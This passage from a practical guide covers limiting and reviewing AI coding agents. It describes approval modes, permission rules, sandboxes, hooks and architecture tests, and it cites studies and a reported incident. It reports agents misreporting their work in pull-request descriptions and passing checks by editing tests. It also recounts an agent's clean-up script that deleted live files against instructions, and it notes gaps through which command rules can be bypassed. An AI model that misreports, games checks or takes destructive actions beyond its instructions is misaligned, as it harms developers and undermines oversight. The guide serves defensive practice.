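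Line 2 adapts the sentence that Xu and Wu tested. They put theirs in the user-level file and had no list of exceptions, so this version is untested. Without the exceptions, if somebody merged `export.py` at the root by mistake, an agent following the existing code might put the next export there too.

Line 3 names the right folder for the misplaced file and rules out the wrong one. A reviewer can check whether the agent followed both instructions by looking at the paths in a diff.

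Line 4 prevents a route or an export from running its own database query. It has to be in the root file because an agent working in `routes/` might not load an instruction file in `repositories/`.

Line 5 settles the choice between `csv` and pandas. The second half covers every other library, at the price of an occasional question.

Line 6 specifies where the summary and the scripts go. It leaves out the longer documentation instructions that a project with many documents might need, because most tasks don't involve documentation.

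Line 7 is partly a description, so it isn't marked FIXED. If the team reorganises its tests, the agent should follow the new layout and report that the line is out of date. The command is worth including because agents tend to use tools named in an instruction file. If the full suite were slow, line 7 would be the place to mention it.

The file has no overview of the project, no formatting rules and no advice to write good code. The developer can test whether it works in a few minutes by checking out the repository as it was before the export, adding the file, sending the original one-line request a few times in new sessions, and looking at where the agent puts the code.

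## Limiting, checking and undoing an agent's changes

An agent can still break any rule in the task service's `AGENTS.md`. Anthropic notes in its Claude Code documentation that instructions in a prompt or `CLAUDE.md` affect what Claude tries to do, but not what the harness lets it do. Developers who need a rule to hold can enforce it with software.

| Limit | What it can block | What it cannot judge | Interruptions |
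|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Any action the developer refuses | Anything, since the developer does the judging | One for each action |
| Path or command rule | Edits to certain files, commands with certain text | Whether the code in a permitted file is any good | None for a ban, one each time for an "ask" rule |
| Sandbox | Writes outside permitted folders, network access | Anything inside those folders | A few, when the work needs more access |
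| Hook | Whatever a script can detect in a single action | Matters of taste or meaning | None, unless it blocks something legitimate |
| Architecture test | A merge with forbidden imports | Whether code with permitted imports is in the right place | None until it fails |

### Approval modes

Claude Code has six approval modes, which differ in how much the agent can do without asking. In Manual mode, the developer of the task service would see the path `export.py` in a prompt before the agent created the file. They could select "No", press Tab and type "put this in `services/`", and the agent would continue with that correction. If they selected "No" without adding a comment, the agent would stop.

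In `acceptEdits` mode, the agent creates and edits files in the working directory without asking. Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends this mode for developers who prefer to review changes afterwards. The agent can also run `mv` and `rm` there, so it can delete project files without a prompt. Plan mode blocks edits until the developer approves a plan, so the developer can easily get a list of the intended files before any of them exist.

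Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the developer. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier blocks anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's environment. It trusts the working directory, so it is unlikely to block a harmless file in the wrong folder. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the prompt explicitly calls for them. Ending a request with "wait for my approval" should therefore still make the agent wait, but it will probably ask fewer questions on its own about choices such as whether to use pandas.

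Other harnesses have similar modes. Barbaste and colleagues found a read-only planning mode in all four harnesses from model makers (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe). Gemini CLI also has a mode named YOLO that approves everything. By default, OpenCode allows nearly every action inside the project and asks about exceptions such as reading `.env`, the file where many projects keep passwords.

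Frequent prompts can push developers towards looser settings. *Stop asking me* (2026) describes a developer's week of trying to approve individual shell commands in Claude Code. The agent kept joining commands together, which triggered more prompts, so he eventually allowed all shell commands and banned a few dangerous ones. This is one user's experience. Claude Code now checks each part of a joined command separately, which may reduce the problem.

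### A path rule for the task service

Claude Code's permission rules are in three lists: deny, ask and allow. The harness checks them in that order and uses the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad ban. A team can commit the rules with the project, in `.claude/settings.json`. The task service might use these:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Edit(/*.py)", "Edit(/requirements.txt)"]
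  }
}
```

The first rule covers Python files directly in the project's root folder. *How to Configure Claude Code Permissions* explains that a path beginning with `/` starts at the project root. The agent would have to ask before creating `export.py` but not `services/task_export.py`. The second rule makes the agent ask before adding pandas to the project's list of dependencies. Both are "ask" rules, so they still force a prompt in auto mode.

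Moving the first rule to the deny list would avoid the prompt, but it would also block legitimate edits to existing files at the root, such as an `app.py` that starts the service. The developer can test the rule by asking the agent to create an empty `rule_test.py` at the root.

An agent can access files through shell commands and the programs they start, as well as through its built-in file tools. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* warns that a control on one route may not cover the other. Claude Code checks the target of a command such as `cat > export.py` against the file rules. But if the agent runs a Python script that creates `export.py`, the harness can check only the command that started the script.

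Rules about commands have a similar gap because they match text. A ban on commands that begin with `git push` misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. The ban on `rm -rf ~` in *Stop asking me* has no wildcard, so it blocks only that exact command. It would not match `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, the command in one of the earlier accidents. Claude Code has a separate check for commands that delete critical folders such as the home directory, but Anthropic warns that a command rule is not a security boundary.

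### Sandboxes

A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict what a running program can reach, so its limits also apply to scripts that the agent writes. Barbaste and colleagues found that sandboxing differs widely among the eleven harnesses. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI have sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows. Claude Code's sandbox relies on Linux and macOS mechanisms, and the developer must switch it on. OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent and Hermes can run the agent's commands in containers or similar environments. Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw have no sandbox by default. Pi's developers chose not to include one, arguing that people could easily mistake a partial sandbox for real protection.

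Codex also makes the `.git` folder, which stores the project's history, read-only, even when the agent is allowed to write to the folder around it. Earlier versions should therefore survive if the agent wrecks the current files.

A sandbox limited to the project folder should prevent accidents such as the deletion of a home directory. It does not prevent the three faults in the task service patch, because they are all inside that folder, where the agent has to write. It can also reduce interruptions, since Claude Code has an option to run sandboxed commands without asking.

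### A hook for new files

Permission rules can't easily separate creating a file from editing one, but a hook can. Claude Code can run a script before each use of a tool, and the script receives the details of the intended action. If it exits with code 2, Claude Code blocks the action and passes the error message to the model. This script blocks new Python and Markdown files at the root:

```python
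import json, os, sys
from pathlib import Path

call = json.load(sys.stdin)
root = Path(os.environ["CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR"]).resolve()
path = Path(call["tool_input"]["file_path"]).resolve()

if path.parent == root and path.suffix in {".py", ".md"} and not path.exists():
    print("Create no new files at the root. Application logic goes in "
          "services/, scripts in scratch/, summaries in your final message.",
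          file=sys.stderr)
    sys.exit(2)
```

The developer registers it in the settings file as a `PreToolUse` hook for the `Edit` and `Write` tools. The hook would have blocked `export.py`, `try_export.py` and `EXPORT_SUMMARY.md` when the agent first tried to create them with those tools, but the agent could still have edited an existing `app.py` or `README.md`. The error message lists the right places for new files, so the agent can correct itself without interrupting anyone. If the hook replaces the "ask" rule for Python files, the developer gets no prompts about them.

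The hook doesn't run when a shell command creates the file, and it would accept a five-page report in `services/`. It also blocks a new root file that the developer wants, so the developer has to create it by hand or switch the hook off. Codex has adopted nearly the same names for its hook events, so a team that uses both tools can probably reuse most of the script.

### A layer test

Line 4 of the task service's `AGENTS.md` reserves database queries for `repositories/`. A path rule can't enforce this, because the agent may legitimately edit `routes/tasks.py` and put a query in it. An architecture test can check the imports instead. Assuming the service uses SQLAlchemy or Python's built-in `sqlite3`, the team could save this as `tests/test_architecture.py`:

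```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path

DATABASE_PACKAGES = {"sqlalchemy", "sqlite3"}

def imported_packages(path):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            yield from (name.name.split(".")[0] for name in node.names)
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.level == 0:
            yield node.module.split(".")[0]

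def test_only_repositories_import_the_database():
    files = [*Path(".").glob("*.py"), *Path("routes").rglob("*.py"),
             *Path("services").rglob("*.py")]
    broken = [str(f) for f in files
              if DATABASE_PACKAGES & set(imported_packages(f))]
    assert broken == []
```

The test reads every Python file at the root, in `routes/` and in `services/`. If any of them import a database package, it fails and lists those files. The agent runs `pytest tests/` before it finishes, as line 7 of `AGENTS.md` requires, so it can still correct the code if the test fails.

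The test will miss some violations. A route can run its own query without importing SQLAlchemy if it imports a ready-made database connection from `repositories/`. The test also accepts an `export.py` at the root that contains no query, so the team also needs the hook or the path rule. The developer should run the test on the existing code first, since old files may break the rule. An agent can make a failing test pass by editing the test, so `Edit(/tests/test_architecture.py)` is a good entry for the deny list.

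### Turning the whole instruction file into checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) automates this step. A parser splits an instruction file into separate rules, and a language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own. An agent then writes a Python check for each rule where possible. Some checks intercept forbidden commands, some search the code for forbidden patterns, and others inspect file paths and imports. One check, based on the instruction file of Microsoft's VS Code editor, rejects a new file placed directly in a folder that should contain only four named subfolders. For rules that code can't check, such as not using another component's storage, a language model warns without blocking anything.

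Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another set of real issues from 12 Python projects. GPT-5.2 attempted each task in OpenCode, once with only the `AGENTS.md` and once with ContextCov, which sent violations back to the agent for up to five rounds of correction. The final patch broke no checked rule in 88.3% of tasks with ContextCov, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. The violations that remained with ContextCov all concerned code patterns, not commands or architecture.

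The difference probably overstates the benefit, because the same checks sent the agent back and scored the result. People who examined 384 violations the checks had flagged in the projects' existing code agreed with 83%, so about one flag in six was wrong. Nobody measured how many violations the checks missed. The instruction files were also artificial, because a language model had compiled them from the projects' documentation and settings.

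In a third set of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised each patch against the `AGENTS.md`, and the paper reports compliance of only 50.3%. This figure may be the critic's verdict and not the result of the checks, because the paper gives exactly the same numbers for these patches when the critic judges them.

With ContextCov's checks, the agent resolved 172 of the 300 tasks, compared with 159 without them (p = 0.031), but the median task took 240 seconds instead of 185. ContextCov interprets vague rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three rival package managers throughout the project, even if the developer meant it for only one folder. For a file as short as the task service's, writing two or three checks by hand is simpler.

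### Patches that pass tests but that maintainers would reject

When the agent finishes, the developer usually has a set of passing tests and a summary of the work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Parker Whitfill and colleagues studied how well passing tests predict whether a project would accept a patch. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

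Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for issues in those projects. Most of the patches had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and were not told which patches came from an AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so an agent's patch can fail review partly because reviewers disagree.

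After adjusting for this, METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agents' passing patches. The published averages imply that maintainers accepted about 37% of those patches. Dividing that by the 68% acceptance rate for human patches gives 55%, a shortfall of 45%.

The maintainers rejected patches mainly because the patches did not really fix the issue, broke other code, or had poor code quality, which includes verbose code and code that ignores the project's standards. Misplaced code and unwanted designs would mostly count as poor code quality, but METR didn't count them separately. Code quality was the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5 was clearly weaker on it than the Anthropic models.

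The researchers deleted leftover debugging files before the review and asked the maintainers not to reject patches for lacking tests, which made the agents look better than they would in practice. Other conditions worked against the agents. They had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The maintainers also had to review without the projects' automatic checks. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompts could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

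Even incorrect code can pass the tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests were wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that the correctness of many suspicious patches was uncertain because the issue did not fully specify what the code should do. The one-line request for a CSV export is also underspecified.

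Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests can reject a different but valid solution. A failing test is therefore a reason to read both the test and the code.

### Summaries that don't match the code

The agent's own summary also needs checking, because developers in Tang and colleagues' sessions often caught agents misreporting their work. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five agents with the changes made. They scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of code, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task.

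They found a serious mismatch in 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The true rate is uncertain and may well be higher. In a hand-labelled sample, the score flagged only 55% of the mismatched descriptions, and 74% of the descriptions it flagged were real mismatches.

The researchers then classified 432 pull requests that people had judged partly or wholly inconsistent. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that were not in the code. The description left out significant changes in another 22.0% and contained generic or unfinished text in 18.8%.

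Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the rest, but this gap is largely due to GitHub Copilot. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 pull requests with a serious mismatch, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. The difference is still clear, but it doesn't prove that the descriptions caused the rejections.

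Gong and colleagues suggest three quick checks: that the diff isn't empty, that the description isn't too short for the amount of code, and that no template text is left over. None of these would catch the most likely problem in the task service, where the description "Added CSV export of a project's tasks" is true but omits pandas.

### An order for the review

A reviewer can start with the quickest checks. If one shows that a file needs rewriting, there is no point in checking how that file formats dates. We found no test of the order below, so it is based on that reasoning alone.

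Suppose the agent had worked without any of the limits above and left its original patch in the task service. `git status --short --untracked-files=all` would show this:

```
 M requirements.txt
 M routes/tasks.py
?? EXPORT_SUMMARY.md
?? export.py
?? try_export.py
```

1. List the files. The feature needs a service file, a route and a test. This list has no test, and it has two files that the feature doesn't need, `EXPORT_SUMMARY.md` and `try_export.py`. The reviewer should also compare the list with the approved plan, if there is one.
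2. Check the location of each new file. `export.py` contains application logic and should be in `services/`.
3. Look for new dependencies. `git diff requirements.txt` shows the added line for pandas. The imports in new files need a look as well, because an agent can use a package that happens to be on the developer's machine without adding it to the list.
4. Look for parallel implementations. `export.py` contains a query for a project's tasks, so the reviewer searches `repositories/` for the name of the database table and finds an existing function that does the same job. Searching for the new function's name would not have worked, since the agent chose a different one.
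5. Read the changes to existing files and ask why the export needs each one. In `routes/tasks.py`, the one to question is the `or []`. An agent's self-audit can help here, although it misses most unneeded changes.
6. Check correctness last. Besides running the tests, the reviewer could export an empty project, a task with a comma in its title, and a project that belongs to another user, which the service should refuse. A title that begins with `=` is also worth trying, because a spreadsheet may run it as a formula.

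In this case the reviewer would stop after the fourth step, because most of the code in `export.py` has to change before anyone needs to check its output.

### Reverting or repairing

The reviewer can ask the agent to repair the patch, or undo it and start again. Repair makes sense when the fault is small and separate from the rest. The developer can delete a summary or move an otherwise good file in a minute without the agent.

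When the same code has several faults, reverting it is usually better than repairing it. During a repair, the rejected version stays in the conversation, and agents can copy a poor example as easily as a good one. Repairs also add edits that someone has to review. The Cursor user whose controller was put in the wrong folder used many tokens on failed repairs, and Kim and colleagues found agents overwriting their own correct work. We found no experiment that directly compares repairing with starting over.

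For the task service, the developer could set the patch aside with this command:

```
git stash push --include-untracked -m "first CSV export attempt"
```

This returns the project to its last commit but keeps the patch, including the new files, in case some of it proves useful. It leaves ignored files, such as those in `scratch/`, where they are. The developer then starts a new session with a request that specifies the location and the library.

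The command is safe only if the developer committed their own work before the agent began. Otherwise it sets that work aside along with the agent's. Small commits during the task also help. If the developer commits the service, the route and any restructuring separately, `git revert` can undo one of them and leave the others in place.

A separate working copy keeps unfinished work further from the agent. This command creates one beside the project, on a new branch:

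```
git worktree add ../task-service-csv -b csv-export
```

Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* lists a `--worktree` option that does much the same for a session. These working copies have separate files but share one stored history, so damage to the main `.git` folder affects them all. A second clone has its own history.

Some harnesses also save checkpoints. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Mistral Vibe saves one for each message from the developer, and OpenCode saves one around each of the agent's steps. These two harnesses can restore both the files and the conversation. Pi can return to an earlier point in the conversation but leaves the files as they are, so developers should find out what their tool restores before they depend on it.

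### The report of 48,218 deleted files

In September 2026, a developer claimed on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since deleted the post, and nobody has independently confirmed the claim.

As TechRadar's *I broke something* retells it, the user asked the agent for 11 repairs to software that analyses old stock-options data. The agent was supposed to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten of the repairs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, which contained 614 Windows junctions, folders that point to another location on the disk. These junctions pointed to the live files. The agent wrote its own clean-up script, which followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to.

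The script removed 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were expected. It also destroyed the stored history in the `.git` folder, so Git could still list file names but not recover the contents. TechRadar's other article, *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, gives a different account of the mistake, in which the script protected junctions at the top level but not the folders nested below them. According to both articles, the agent reported the damage itself.

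Most people who replied on Reddit blamed the user. The project had no copy on GitHub or a similar service, and the user admitted to "not properly using GitHub or another method for immediate corrections". Regular pushes would have limited the loss to changes made since the last push. On this view, the agent made a mistake that any program or colleague might make, and the damage lasted because there was no backup.

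The other reading is that the tool was at fault. The user had reportedly told the agent to leave the working files alone, and a developer can reasonably expect a product to protect files it has no need to touch. Claude Code's permission rules check commands, but they can't detect which files a script will delete once it is running. A sandbox could have stopped the script if the live files were outside the permitted folder, but Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and relies on mechanisms that Windows doesn't have. Codex would probably have protected the `.git` folder by default.

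The account leaves out the facts that would help most in choosing between these readings: which approval mode the user had chosen, whether Claude Code asked before running the script, and whether the live files were inside the working directory. The case against the tool is stronger if the agent ran the script under the default settings than if the user had turned the prompts off and so accepted more of the risk. The missing backup is the best-supported detail, because the user admitted it.

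Developers would still need a backup if agents had better defaults, because disks can also fail. For code, running `git push` after each accepted commit is enough, provided the agent can't delete branches on the server. Git doesn't back up ignored files, large datasets left out of the repository or uncommitted changes, so these need an ordinary backup on another machine. A synchronised folder is a poor substitute because it may copy deletions too. Restoring a few files before giving the agent a large task will show whether the backup works.
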